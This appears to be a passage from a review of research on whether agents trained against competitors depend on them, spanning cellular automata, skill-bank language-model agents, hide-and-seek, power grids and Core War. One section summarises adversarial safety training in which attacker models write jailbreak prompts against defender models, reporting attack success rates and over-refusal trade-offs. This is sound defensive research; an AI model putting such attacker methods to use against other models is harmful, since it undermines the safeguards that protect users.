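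Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2026), in *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection*, simulated colonies whose members could graze by moving slowly, or exchange resources when they met, with the richer one losing what the poorer one gained. Selection between colonies shaped both a controller that all members shared and a small network that produced their mutations. Ablations suggested that the shared controller accounted for most of the performance. The learned mutations added a smaller but systematic improvement until performance levelled off.

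The exchange is a form of competition that would be easy to remove by setting its rate to zero. Doing this in a finished colony would leave grazing available and show whether the members could still do it. A colony that had evolved without exchange could then be tested both with and without it for comparison.

### Networks that keep learning as they compete

All these tests work only if the experimenter can freeze the agent, but in two systems from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, learning is part of how the system runs. *Petri Dish NCA*, by Zhang, Risi and Darlow, puts up to 15 neural cellular automata on one grid, where they act as species competing for the same cells. A neural cellular automaton is a small network that repeatedly updates each cell of a grid from the state of neighbouring cells.

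Each species proposes an attack and a defence for a cell. Its strength depends on how well its attack matches the defences of the others and of a fixed background, and a softmax function turns the strengths into shares:

shareₖ = exp(strengthₖ) / Σⱼ exp(strengthⱼ)

If two species have strengths of 1 and 0, their shares are 0.73 and 0.27. A species loses a cell when its share there falls below a threshold. Each species adjusts its weights by gradient descent to increase its total share across the grid, and it does this throughout the run, with no separate test phase.

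Some species appeared to pair up, their territories growing and shrinking together. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a sign of cooperation, and each partner may also have come to need the other. But the researchers report no run in which learning stopped or one member of a pair was removed. Two species could also rise and fall together because both were responding to a third.

A good score for such a test would be the time a frozen species takes to spread from a few cells to half of an empty grid. The species would need to be timed first against the background alone, then with its former partner present. Territory would be a poor score because a species will usually gain ground when a rival disappears, however badly it now performs.

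The later system is a browser platform that lets people watch and disturb the competition. According to Sakana AI's announcement, *Digital Ecosystems*, learning stabilises the system by pushing back species that overextend and helping those that stagnate. The announcement gives no comparison with learning switched off.

Results from the original Petri Dish system cast doubt on learning as the general cause. Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolving Many Worlds* that the system's worlds often freeze, turn into noise, or end with one species everywhere. They say that gradient descent tends to reinforce dominant patterns. They kept several species together by running 30 worlds in parallel and replacing the least novel with altered copies of better ones, which penalised worlds that one species had taken over.

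The two systems also train their species towards different goals. In the original, each species only tries to grow. Darlow, in *Digital Ecosystems*, describes a training goal that gives most weight to the weakest species and rewards even populations. The stability may therefore come from this goal. The platform also helps small species directly, by adding

10 × 0.4 × max(0, 1/N − p)

to their competitive score, where N is the number of species and p is a species' share of the population. With five species, one that holds 5 per cent gets a bonus of 0.6. At the usual settings, that multiplies its odds of holding a cell by about 1.8, and the bonus would remain if learning stopped.

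The platform has a tool for erasing a species, but Darlow doesn't report removing one permanently. In one run he erased two broad strips of the grid, including the walls. One species filled the gaps first, and its competitors grew back within about 70 steps. Every species kept learning and the training goal held back the leading one, so the run shows how the whole system recovers but not what any one species could do alone. If a species almost disappears, the platform adds five new cells of it. Darlow notes that turning this off would show whether the balance between species can sustain itself.

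Saved checkpoints would make the missing experiment fairly easy. An experimenter could run three branches from one checkpoint, one with learning on, one with learning off, and one in which species learn only to grow. The bonus and the replanting should be off in all three. Each branch would need several repeats, because two runs from the same checkpoint with the same settings have different owners for roughly 26 per cent of cells after 94 steps. Erasing a species from the branch with learning off would then be an ordinary removal test.

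Ge and Cheng have already had learned controllers compete with their weights frozen. They trained 18 populations under six combinations of learning method and network type, then entered one saved controller from each population in the contests. Controllers that had used reinforcement learning scored higher in training than those that had only evolved, but the winners of the frozen contests varied with the network type, the saved controller and the setting. In contests between six controllers, no kind won consistently. A planned survival test could not distinguish the controllers because they all scored at the bottom of the scale.

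Removing a species from that world would also change conditions for the remaining cells. Each cell uses energy faster once the total population exceeds 800. With 1,400 cells alive, each uses energy at about 22 times the basic rate. If a species with 600 of those cells disappears, the others return to the basic rate. Any surviving controller would benefit from this, so the test would also need to include a controller raised alone.

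## Language-model agents that depend on the skill bank they trained with

Some language-model agents train together with a skill bank, a store of short written advice about their tasks. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, tested what happens when the bank changes or disappears. On a set of household tasks, one agent succeeded 84.1 per cent of the time with its bank and 57.6 per cent without it. Although the bank helps the agent rather than competing with it, it changes during training as a rival would, and an experimenter can remove it without altering the agent. The paper's theory of this dependence predicts the opposite result if the partner is selected to make the agent fail. Developers who train language models to resist attacks use partners of roughly that kind.

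### An agent and its written advice

The agent's policy is a language model whose weights change during training, and the bank is text that the model reads. In *SkillRL* (2026), one of the methods tested, the prompt for each step contains the task, the skills retrieved from the bank, the latest observations and actions, and the available actions. One skill for household tasks is to pick up any needed object as soon as it is within reach.

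Training alternates between two steps. The policy step adjusts the model's weights so that the model succeeds more often with the current bank. The bank step proposes adding, changing or deleting skills, and keeps a change if it helps the current policy. Methods apply this rule differently. SkillRL adds a skill if it doesn't lower the reward on sampled tasks, and never removes one. ReSkill holds at most eight skills and replaces one only when the new skill seems to do better.

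Developers then report how well the final policy does with the final bank, so the score has the weakness described in the first section, because the agent is tested with its partner present. After release, people may edit the bank far more often than they retrain the model.

### Why rewriting the final bank should not help

Let J(θ,S) be the success rate of a policy with weights θ when it uses bank S. Training ends with policy θ\* and bank S\*. C is the set of candidate banks in the last round, and B(S\*) is a set of rewrites of the final bank, which change the text of its skills but not which skills it contains. B(S\*) also includes S\* itself. Feng and colleagues make two assumptions:

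1. The final bank is the best candidate for the final policy, so J(θ\*,S\*) ≥ J(θ\*,S) for every S in C.
2. The candidates include all the rewrites, so B(S\*) ⊆ C.

Any rewrite S′ is then one of the candidates, and J(θ\*,S′) ≤ J(θ\*,S\*). A rewrite can leave the score unchanged or lower it, but can't raise it. The largest possible loss is the fragility,

Φ(θ,S) = J(θ,S) − min over S′ in B(S) of J(θ,S′).

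If a policy scores 0.80 with its own bank and 0.80, 0.74 and 0.65 with three rewrites (invented numbers), its fragility is 0.15.

The proposition follows almost immediately from its assumptions, which real methods don't fully satisfy because they try a limited number of changes instead of every rewrite. The same inequality would hold without coevolution, if the policy never changed and someone chose the best bank for it. The proposition also doesn't predict how large the loss will be or whether it grows with training.

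A small model in the paper's appendix shows how it could grow. An agent has to guess a yes-or-no answer from two noisy signals, one in the meaning of a skill and one in its wording. The squared signal-to-noise ratios are a for the meaning and b for the wording. An agent that weights the signals in the best way succeeds with probability

N(√(a + b)) before rewording, and N(a/√(a + b)) after it,

where N is the cumulative normal distribution. The value of a is fixed, but selection favours banks with a larger b, since a clearer cue in the wording helps the agent. With a = 1 and b = 0, the agent succeeds 84 per cent of the time in both cases. With b = 3, it succeeds 98 per cent of the time before rewording and 69 per cent after. It now does worse with a reworded bank than an agent that had always ignored the wording, because it still gives weight to a signal that has turned into noise.

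### Selecting the partner that does most harm

Now suppose that training keeps the candidate with which the current policy scores lowest, and that the candidates again include every rewrite of the one it keeps. Then no rewrite can lower the score, so Φ = 0. Feng and colleagues conclude that the fragility comes from selecting a helpful partner, not from coevolution as such.

An agent can have zero fragility and still perform badly, as one that fails at every task does. The result also describes the policy only until its next update. Feng and colleagues argue that training with the worst bank raises the policy's worst-case score, but this holds only if the policy doesn't get worse with other banks. Suppose it scores 0.55 with bank A and 0.60 with bank B, so training selects A. If training raises its score with A to 0.70 but lowers its score with B to 0.50, its worst-case score falls from 0.55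 to 0.50. Self-play agents that forget how to beat earlier opponents have the same problem.

### Five kinds of change to the bank

Feng and colleagues tested four training methods in six settings. They froze each policy and changed its bank in five ways:

- Rewording kept the meaning of each skill.
- Incomplete skills lacked a necessary step or contained irrelevant material.
- Misleading skills recommended a wrong strategy, such as putting an object away without cooling it when the task required cooling.
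- Changes of composition added, removed or mixed versions of skills.
- Removal left the agent with no bank.

GPT-4o wrote the altered text. For the first three changes, the agent received the same skills with only their wording or advice altered, so a different choice of skills couldn't explain the result. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Method and tasks | Original bank | Reworded | Incomplete | Misleading | No bank | Largest loss from rewriting |
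|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRL, household tasks (ALFWorld) | 88.8 | 78.6 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 74.5 | 10.2 |
| SkillRL, online shopping (WebShop) | 52.4 | 51.5 | 47.4 | 51.7 | 45.9 | 5.0 |
| ReSkill, science procedures (ScienceWorld) | 50.3 | 39.4 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 34.2 | 10.9 |
| ReSkill, household tasks (ALFWorld) | 76.9 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 63.3 | 12.6 |
| Evolving-RL, web navigation (Mind2Web) | 25.2 | 23.2 | 20.3 | 20.4 | 15.8 | 4.9 |
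| ARISE, competition mathematics (AMC23) | 87.4 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 6.5 |

The most damaging rewrite lowered the agents' performance by 5 to 13 percentage points, or 52 to 93 per cent of what they had gained from having a bank. Even so, every agent did better with a damaged bank than with none.

Rewording the skills hurt performance more than any other change in three of the six settings. In ScienceWorld it lowered the score by 10.9 points, while wrong advice lowered it by only 2.6. We would expect the reverse from an agent that followed the meaning of its advice, so this agent had probably learned to respond to particular phrases. The rewording seems to have preserved the skills' meaning. Two language models judged all 190 reworded skills from the SkillRL and ReSkill settings equivalent to the originals, and a person who checked half of them agreed. One of the models had also done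 the rewording, but the other came from a different company.

However, the ScienceWorld bank had only seven skills, and Feng and colleagues tested only one rewording of it. They repeated the tests with new random seeds, but one unlucky phrase could still account for much of the loss. The loss also varied greatly over the training run. At step 240, rewording cut the success rate from 36.4 to 2.7 per cent, but at step 300 it cut the rate only from 50.3 to about 40 per cent.

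None of the three kinds of rewrite raised the score by more than chance variation in any setting, so all 18 results are consistent with the proposition. This is weaker support than it seems, because twelve of the rewrites were meant to make the advice worse. Only the six rewordings could easily have either raised or lowered the score.

Feng and colleagues turned these tests into an audit called CODA, which developers can apply to a finished policy and bank. To pass, an agent must do better with its bank than without it. Incomplete or misleading skills must not push it significantly below its score without a bank, and rewording the skills must not change the outcomes of individual tasks more than chance would. All six agents met the first two conditions and failed the third. Rewording changed the outcome of 13 to 23 per cent of tasks, compared with 6 to 8 per cent between two runs with the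 original bank. In the shopping setting, it changed the outcome of about 17 per cent of tasks, but the overall success rate fell by less than a point because new successes nearly cancelled new failures.

### How the dependence grew

To see when the dependence arose, Feng and colleagues went back to policies saved earlier in training and tested them with the final bank and its altered versions. In five of the six settings, the loss from at least one kind of rewriting increased significantly as training went on. The exception was SkillRL in WebShop. These are some of the results for SkillRL on household tasks:

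| Training step | Final bank | Final bank, reworded | No bank | Loss on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2% | 5.7% | 21.7% | −16.5 points |
| 20 | 21.4% | 27.9% | 27.9% | −6.5 points |
| 40 | 55.2% | 50.7% | 46.0% | 9.2 points |
| 70 | 83.3% | 75.1% | 63.6% | 19.7 points |
| 90 | 88.8% | 77.6% | 73.3% | 15.5 points |

Before training, the model succeeded about four times as often without the skill bank as with it. By step 40, the policy did better with the bank, but rewording the bank had also begun to lower its performance.

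The loss was likely to grow somewhat as scores rose, because a policy that rarely succeeds can't lose much. Feng and colleagues therefore also calculated the share of its success that each policy kept after rewording. This share fell from 92 per cent at step 40 to 87 per cent at step 90, so higher scores don't explain the whole increase in the loss. However, each setting had only one training run, and repeated tests of the same run can't show how much results would vary between runs.

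Across 32 saved policies from the two SkillRL runs, those whose scores fell more without the skill bank also tended to lose more when the bank was altered (rank correlation 0.82). Both drops are measured from the same score with the intact bank, so random error in that score shifts them in the same direction and would produce some correlation by itself.

### A policy trained without any bank

The figures of 84.1 and 57.6 per cent come from a separate comparison on the household tasks, in which Feng and colleagues also trained a policy with the skill bank switched off from the start. The results fill three of the four cells:

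| Policy | Tested with the bank | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the bank | 84.1% | 57.6% |
| Trained without it | Missing | 70.6% |

Without its bank, the policy trained with one scored 13 points lower than the policy trained without one. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that training with the bank weakened the policy's ability to act alone. They warn that the evaluations differed. The policy trained without a bank was tested on 64 tasks in a text-only version of ALFWorld, while the policy trained with one was tested on 140 tasks in a version connected to a simulator.

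The figure of 70.6 also averages the last five saved policies of an unstable run, which peaked at 87.5 per cent and then fell to 53.1. At its peak, the policy without a bank did about as well as the other policy did with one.

The main results for the same method and tasks are higher than those in the separate comparison, at 88.8 per cent with the bank and 74.5 per cent without it. In the main results, the policy trained with the bank does slightly better alone than the one that never had it. The difference may arise because the separate comparison used the bank from step 115, while the main results stop at step 90. In both sets of results, the policy does considerably worse without its bank, but only the separate comparison suggests that it became worse at acting alone.

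The missing cell is the score of the policy trained without a bank when it receives one. On the figures in the table, acquired dependence is

(84.1 − 57.6) − [J(S,c) − 70.6],

where J(S,c) is the missing score. It would be zero only if the bank raised the second policy from 70.6 to 97.1 per cent, which is unlikely. With the main results in the first bracket, 84.9 per cent would be enough, and good advice might achieve that. The untrained model offers a partial substitute, since the bank lowered its score by 16.5 points, but a model with no practice at the tasks may simply have been unable to use the advice. Filling the cell would need no further training, only a run of the second policy with the bank in its prompt.

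Feng and colleagues did not test a remedy, but they suggest training the policy with a range of altered banks instead of one, much as Singh's opponent mixing varied the opponent. In their small model, this makes the agent rely less on wording but somewhat lowers its best score.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

Feng and colleagues cite the joint training of attackers and defenders as an example of the reversed rule. An attacker model writes prompts meant to get a harmful answer from a defender model, which learns to resist them. Training usually also includes harmless requests, because a defender that saw only attacks could succeed by refusing everything.

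The match with the reversed rule is imperfect. In AdvGame, the method from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is rewarded when the defender answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. If the attacker were rewarded simply for minimising the defender's score, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal. Even an attacker with exactly opposed rewards would find only some of the prompts that work, so training may never include the worst case.

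Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use opposed rewards for the basic game. Their method, Self-RedTeam, trains a single model as both attacker and defender. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender would respond safely to every prompt, provided that a plain refusal scores zero and unsafe answers score less. The defender can guarantee a score of zero by always refusing, so it can't score less at an equilibrium. If any prompt pushed its score below zero, the attacker would switch to that prompt, so no such prompt can exist at an equilibrium. They acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

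### Defenders facing attacks from outside their training

Liu and colleagues tested their defenders against three automated attack methods that they had not used in training. These methods adapt to the model they attack, so they are harder to defend against than a fixed list of prompts. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after self-play.

| Model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
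|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 88 → 62 | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 88 → 80 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 76 → 66 | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 |

All nine rates fell, so the defenders had learned to resist more than their own attacker. But X-Teaming still succeeded in most cases. The comparison is also with the models before the extra safety training, so training against a fixed set of attacks might have helped just as much.

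Liu and colleagues checked this with the largest model, using collections of attack prompts from other sources:

| Collection | Before training | After training on fixed attacks | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 9.4% | 5.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 51.4% | 27.2% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 12.2% | 4.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.3% | 4.6% |

The defender trained on fixed attacks soon became nearly perfect in training, but it was weaker than the self-play defender on every collection. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The comparison somewhat favours self-play because it used about 50 per cent more training examples. When they added ordinary conversations to both kinds of training, the self-play defender's lead stayed about the same on WildGuardTest and shrank by nearly half on WildJailbreak and HarmBench. The lead disappeared on DAN, where the rates were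 10.6 per cent for self-play and 10.4 per cent for fixed attacks.

A removal test for a defender uses ordinary requests and no attacker. In a test of general conversation, the model's win rate against GPT-4o fell from 36.9 to 21.0 per cent after self-play. It fell almost as far, to 22.5 per cent, after training on fixed attacks, so an adapting attacker was not the main cause. With ordinary conversations added to the training, the win rate was 38.1 per cent after self-play and 35.5 per cent after training on fixed attacks.

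Training against an adapting attacker doesn't always make a defender harder to attack. *MAGIC* (2026) compares several ways of training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. When only the defender learned, 2.8 per cent of the WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, compared with 4.1 per cent when the attacker learned too. But the defender that learned alone answered only 68 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, while the one that learned alongside the attacker answered 84 per cent. The adapting attacker mainly helped the defender tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The full method, which also fine-tunes the model beforehand, answered 95.6 per cent of those harmless requests but let 28.1 per cent of the attacks through.

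Unfamiliar attacks also exposed a weakness in AdvGRPO, a method that Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used in *Learning to Attack and Defend* to train separate attackers and defenders. All the defenders below started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Training | Successful attacks, HarmBench | Successful attacks, DAN |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 18.8% | 39.3% |
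| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 36.6% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 10.3% |
| AdvGRPO, attacker with 7 billion parameters | 8.1% | 25.7% |
| AdvGRPO, attacker with 14 billion parameters | 4.7% | 24.0% |

With the larger attacker, AdvGRPO cut successful attacks by 75 per cent on HarmBench but by only 39 per cent on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker had settled on a few similar approaches during training, and suggest this left the defender unprepared for the DAN prompts, which differ in style. AdvGame did equally well on HarmBench and far better on DAN, so joint training does not always leave such a gap.

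The ranking of the methods is less certain than the gap. The figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame come from Paulus and colleagues, who developed AdvGame. Liu and colleagues reported a much better result for Self-RedTeam with the same base model, a fall from 39.0 to 22.2 per cent on DAN.

Bullwinkel and colleagues propose adding attacks from other sources to training. Other researchers have already trained a defender against a varied population of attackers, which Zong and colleagues describe as a way to avoid overfitting to a single attacker. These remedies resemble the ones for self-play agents. They also need to be tested the way Tseng and colleagues tested retrained Go programs, which here would mean freezing each defender and training a new attacker against it.

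The prediction about fragility needs a narrower test. An experimenter could take the prompts that the final attacker sends, reword them without changing the request, and see whether the frozen defender gives more harmful answers. If the attacker had found the worst prompts for that defender, no rewording would lead to more harmful answers.

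## Skills that remain after the opponents are gone

Agents trained with an opponent don't always perform worse without one. For example, programs that practised running a simulated power grid under attack ran it better in calm conditions than programs without that practice. In other experiments, agents applied some of what they had learned in competition to tasks without opponents, or did well against opponents they had not trained with. These results are evidence against a general rule that competition makes agents dependent on their opponents, though few of them come from a proper removal test.

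### Hide-and-seek players on five solo tasks

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in teams of one to three. The arena held walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, hiders gained a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise, while seekers got the opposite. Neither side received a reward for touching the boxes or ramps.

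The hiders and seekers learned to use boxes and ramps in response to each other. After about 25 million games, the hiders were locking boxes together into forts. After about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to get in, and by about 110 million the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the arena. By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to ride to the fort on top of a box, and the hiders responded by locking every box they could.

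Baker and colleagues then moved the agents to five tasks with no opponent. They compared these agents with some that learned each task from scratch and others that had first trained by curiosity, earning rewards for reaching situations they had rarely been in.

| Task | What the agent had to do | How the hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes slide out of sight, then predict how many went left and right | Slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents |
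| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover, using ramps to leave doorless rooms | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents that started from scratch, but slightly slower to reach it |

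Unlike in a removal test, the agents kept learning during these tests. Baker and colleagues reset the last layer of each network before every task and trained it again, so the results show whether competition had prepared the agents to learn something new. The three good results suggest that the agents carried something useful into the new tasks. The two poor results are not evidence of dependence, because a skill can work without an opponent and still not help with a new task.

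Memory and navigation seem to have survived more than building skills. Baker and colleagues also tested agents saved at each of the six stages of the arms race. On lock and return, scores rose from stage to stage, and the last agents did 20 per cent better than the first. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, which did not yet use tools, did about as well as later ones. The hiders' long practice at making forts gave them no detectable advantage in building a shelter around a cylinder. Baker and colleagues suspect that the networks had stored their skills in a tangled form that further training couldn't easily reuse.

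Agents from the first stage were very good at counting, but later agents had lost the ability, even though their opponents were still there. A skill can fade during competition if winning no longer depends on it.

The game itself comes closer than the five tasks to testing what hiders do without opponents. The seekers can't move for the first 96 of the game's 240 steps, which is when the hiders build. A trained hider therefore doesn't need an active opponent to make a fort, but it might still need to see one, since the seekers' motionless bodies remain in the arena. Removing the seekers and counting the boxes the hiders lock could settle this. The game's score couldn't, because a hider always counts as hidden when nobody is looking for it.

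### Running a power grid with and without an attacker

Learning to Run a Power Network is a series of contests in which programs operate a simulated electricity grid. A program can change how lines connect at substations or adjust power plant output, and it fails if the grid stops meeting demand. One contest in 2020 had no opponent, while a later one added an opponent that cut power lines.

*Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes the design of this opponent. Once a day, at a random time, it disconnected one of ten lines for four hours, favouring lines that were carrying more than their usual load. It followed this rule throughout and did not learn, so the programs did not coevolve with it.

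Omnes and colleagues then ran four leading entries and a simple baseline program under the conditions of both contests. The scores below also appear in a review of the later contest by Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*. A program scores 0 for doing nothing and 80 for completing every scenario, with up to 20 more for saving costs.

| Program | Opponent available in training | Score without the opponent | Score with it |
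|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agent | Yes | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| binbinchen | Yes | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| lujixiang | Yes | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| zenghsh3 | No | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| reco_powerline (baseline) | – | 25.75 | 10.76 |

All three programs from the contest with an opponent beat zenghsh3 in both conditions. Yet the four-cell formula gives rl_agent a large acquired dependence:

(61.05 − 71.21) − (19.10 − 58.21) = 28.95

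All of this comes from zenghsh3 coping badly with an opponent it had never met, since rl_agent scored 10 points higher when there was no opponent. Subtracting the scores gives only a rough comparison, because zero in each condition is the score of a program that does nothing, and that program presumably keeps the grid running for less time when an opponent is cutting lines.

The contests are weak evidence that the opponent caused the better scores. Omnes and colleagues warn that they had only one strong program from the contest without an opponent. The programs also came from different teams and used different methods. Although rl_agent and zenghsh3 both came from the Chinese company Baidu, rl_agent used an evolutionary training method that added about 10 points to its score late in the contest. That could account for most of its 13-point lead over zenghsh3 in calm conditions.

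Omnes and colleagues also measured how well the programs prepared for trouble, this time with no opponent at all. At every step, they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and checked whether the rest of the grid would overload. The measure is

Rₜ = Σⱼ wⱼSⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(−λ(j − 1)/(n − 1)),

where Sⱼ is 1 if the grid would cope with losing line j and 0 if it would not. The n lines are in order from worst to best, and Omnes and colleagues chose λ so that the worst fifth would carry 95 per cent of the weight. With ten lines, a program that has prepared for nine of the losses gets only about 22 per cent of the maximum.

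On this measure, rl_agent was clearly the best. Binbinchen and lujixiang, which had also trained with the opponent, did about as well as the simple baseline, and zenghsh3 did slightly worse than all of them on almost every scenario. Training with the same opponent had evidently not taught the first three programs the same skill. Omnes and colleagues suggest that binbinchen and lujixiang relied on repairing damage after an attack, which the measure doesn't count.

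### The same program with different attackers

In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) removed the differences between teams by using one program throughout. They took the winner of the 2020 contest that had no opponent, trained it for 100 rounds in calm conditions, and then trained it for another 100 against an attacker.

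Pan and colleagues compared three attackers. The first cut lines at random, and the second favoured heavily loaded lines, much as the contest opponent had. The third had learned which cuts would lower the program's score the most, and they froze it before the program practised against it. Scores range from −100 to 100.

| Attacker in training | Tested with no attacker | Tested with random cuts | Tested with load-weighted cuts | Tested with the learned attacker |
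|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | −72.1 | −72.9 | −76.5 |
| Random | 42.2 | −60.2 | −51.4 | −85.7 |
| Load-weighted | 44.9 | −69.3 | −54.9 | −82.8 |
| Learned | 56.3 | −24.1 | −16.3 | −39.0 |

Practice against the learned attacker raised the program's score in calm conditions by 15 points, and the program completed all ten calm test scenarios without a blackout. This result from an ordinary removal test is direct evidence against dependence. The program also improved against the two attackers it had not trained with, although it still did far worse under any attack than in calm conditions.

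It is unclear whether the programs in the first row had as much training in total as the others. But the programs that practised against the two simpler attackers had the extra 100 rounds, and their calm scores rose by less than 4 points, so extra training alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

The same table gives another reason to doubt that the opponent caused the contest programs' lead. Practice against load-weighted cuts, the contest's kind of attack, raised the calm score by 3.7 points, which is within the range of chance. The comparison isn't exact, because Pan and colleagues' attackers could strike about every four hours instead of once a day, but the contest teams' better calm scores may well have come mostly from their methods.

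### Core War programs against human-written ones

The power grid gives a program a task even when nobody attacks. In Core War, however, where programs win by overwriting each other's code, a program's only aim is to outlast the others.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to evolve these programs, which players call warriors. Each new warrior evolves against all its predecessors, which stay fixed, so the method is closer to training against a pool of past opponents than to full coevolution.

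According to Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, an announcement of the same work, the warriors gradually became stronger against human-written programs that had played no part in their evolution. This replacement test shows the opposite of competitive overfitting. Some of the human-written programs may have been in the language model's training data, but that alone wouldn't explain why later warriors did better than earlier ones.

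Runs that began with different warriors also converged on similar behaviour, though the warriors' code remained different. This is relevant to a problem Bansal and colleagues found with their fighters, whose past versions all came from one run and could share its weaknesses. In Core War, the run a warrior came from seems to have mattered less as the list of opponents grew. But convergence also carries a risk, because warriors that behave alike may all lose to the same unusual opponent, as several Go programs did.

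A removal test, which runs a warrior alone in memory, would be easy to add. How long the warrior keeps running would be a meaningful score, because it can still crash by overwriting its own code. A warrior that had come to rely on its rivals' code, as Tierra's parasites rely on their hosts' code, would soon stop.

### Predators, prey and held-back opponents

Evolving robots against an archive of past opponents doesn't always produce general skill. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) describes a 1998 experiment in which predator and prey robots evolved against every earlier champion. The robots kept improving against those champions but ended up less effective than robots that had evolved without the archive. Simione and Nolfi attribute this partly to overfitting, and they tried a different remedy on the same kind of robots.

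In their simulation, a predator has 100 seconds to touch a prey in a square arena three metres wide. Each side has a population of 80 robots. The method works as follows:

1. Pick ten opponents that differ in which robots do well against them, and the ten robots that do best against each of these.
2. Evolve the ten robots against the ten opponents for 100 generations.
3. Test the results, along with the original 80 robots, against all 80 opponents, 70 of which took no part in step 2.
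4. Keep the best 80 of these 90 robots, giving more weight to success against strong opponents.

Steps 3 and 4 discard robots that improved against their ten training opponents but got worse against the rest. Simione and Nolfi call such changes opportunistic. They compared the full method with a simplified version that kept this filter but did not choose varied opponents or give extra weight to strong ones. They also ran ordinary coevolution, in which every robot trained against all 80 opponents. They ran each version five times, for 150,000 generations each time.

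Robots from different generations were tested against the final opponents to measure progress. The table shows the last generation at which robots did significantly better than their ancestors.

| Method | Predators still improving at generation | Prey still improving at generation |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Simplified, with the filter only | 90,000 | 110,000 |
| Ordinary coevolution | No clear progress | No clear progress |

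Scores from contemporary matches did not show this progress. With the full method, predators from the last generation scored about 0.6 out of 1 against prey from generation 10,000, but only about 0.25 against contemporary prey, because the prey had improved too.

Simione and Nolfi also matched robots from the full method with opponents from the other two. The full method's predators and prey both did significantly better against these opponents than against opponents from their own method, so the full method had produced stronger robots in both roles. The evidence for this advantage was stronger in the comparison with ordinary coevolution (p < 0.001) than with the simplified version (p < 0.05).

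Comparing the simplified version with ordinary coevolution comes close to isolating the filter's effect. It also shows that meeting many opponents at once isn't enough, since robots in ordinary coevolution faced eight times as many per generation. The held-back opponents came from the same opposing population as the ten in training, but using them to decide which robots to keep was still enough to produce skills that worked against robots from other runs.

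None of this shows how the robots would behave alone. Counting catches or escapes in an empty arena wouldn't measure either robot's skill, because neither would have an opponent. Testing a predator against a motionless or randomly moving dummy would better show whether it needs its prey to flee in the usual way.

### Tactics that need a capable opponent to develop

Researchers sometimes replace a learning opponent with a random one and find that complex behaviour no longer appears. This is evidence about what an agent needs in order to learn. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025) reports such an experiment with a simple game in which an attacker sends units down a ten-lane board towards four defenders.

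The attacker chooses each unit's lane, health, speed and other traits, and stronger units require more energy. The defenders can move sideways, shoot, heal themselves or use a special ability. The attacker wins when a unit gets past the defenders or kills one. Hill counted four tactics after 500 games of training. The defenders could spread out to cover several lanes or concentrate on one. The attacker could send units down opposite sides of the board, which Hill calls flanking, or place a tough unit in front of a dangerous one as a shield.

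| Tactic | Both sides learned | One side learned against a random opponent | Both sides random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders spread out | 92.6% of games | 13.2% | 0.8% |
| Defenders concentrate | 81.4% | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| Attacker flanks | 94.0% | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| Attacker shields a unit | 98.2% | 21.2% | 6.7% |

Games against random opponents also differed greatly in length from games between two learning sides, which lasted 83 steps on average. Defenders that had trained against a random attacker survived for 216 steps against it, while an attacker that had trained against random defenders beat them in 14. Neither needed elaborate tactics to do well against a random opponent.

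Hill counted the tactics in games against the training opponent, so the low rates may partly reflect how few occasions the defenders had to spread out. But the published figures suggest that defenders trained against a random attacker also missed most of their chances, perhaps because its units were too weak for this to matter. When both sides were random, the attacker flanked 0.128 times in a 19-step game. At that rate, it would flank about 1.5 times in 216 steps, yet the defenders trained against it spread out only 0.19 times per game. When both sides had learned, the attacker flanked 4.85 times per game and the defenders spread out 3.61 times.

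Hill concludes that mutual adaptation produces the tactics. But a random opponent is both unskilled and unchanging, and either could explain why the tactics don't appear against it. Training defenders against a frozen copy of a skilled attacker would distinguish these explanations, much as the frozen parasites did in Avida. If the defenders still learned to spread out, that would mean they need a skilled opponent, but not one that is also learning.

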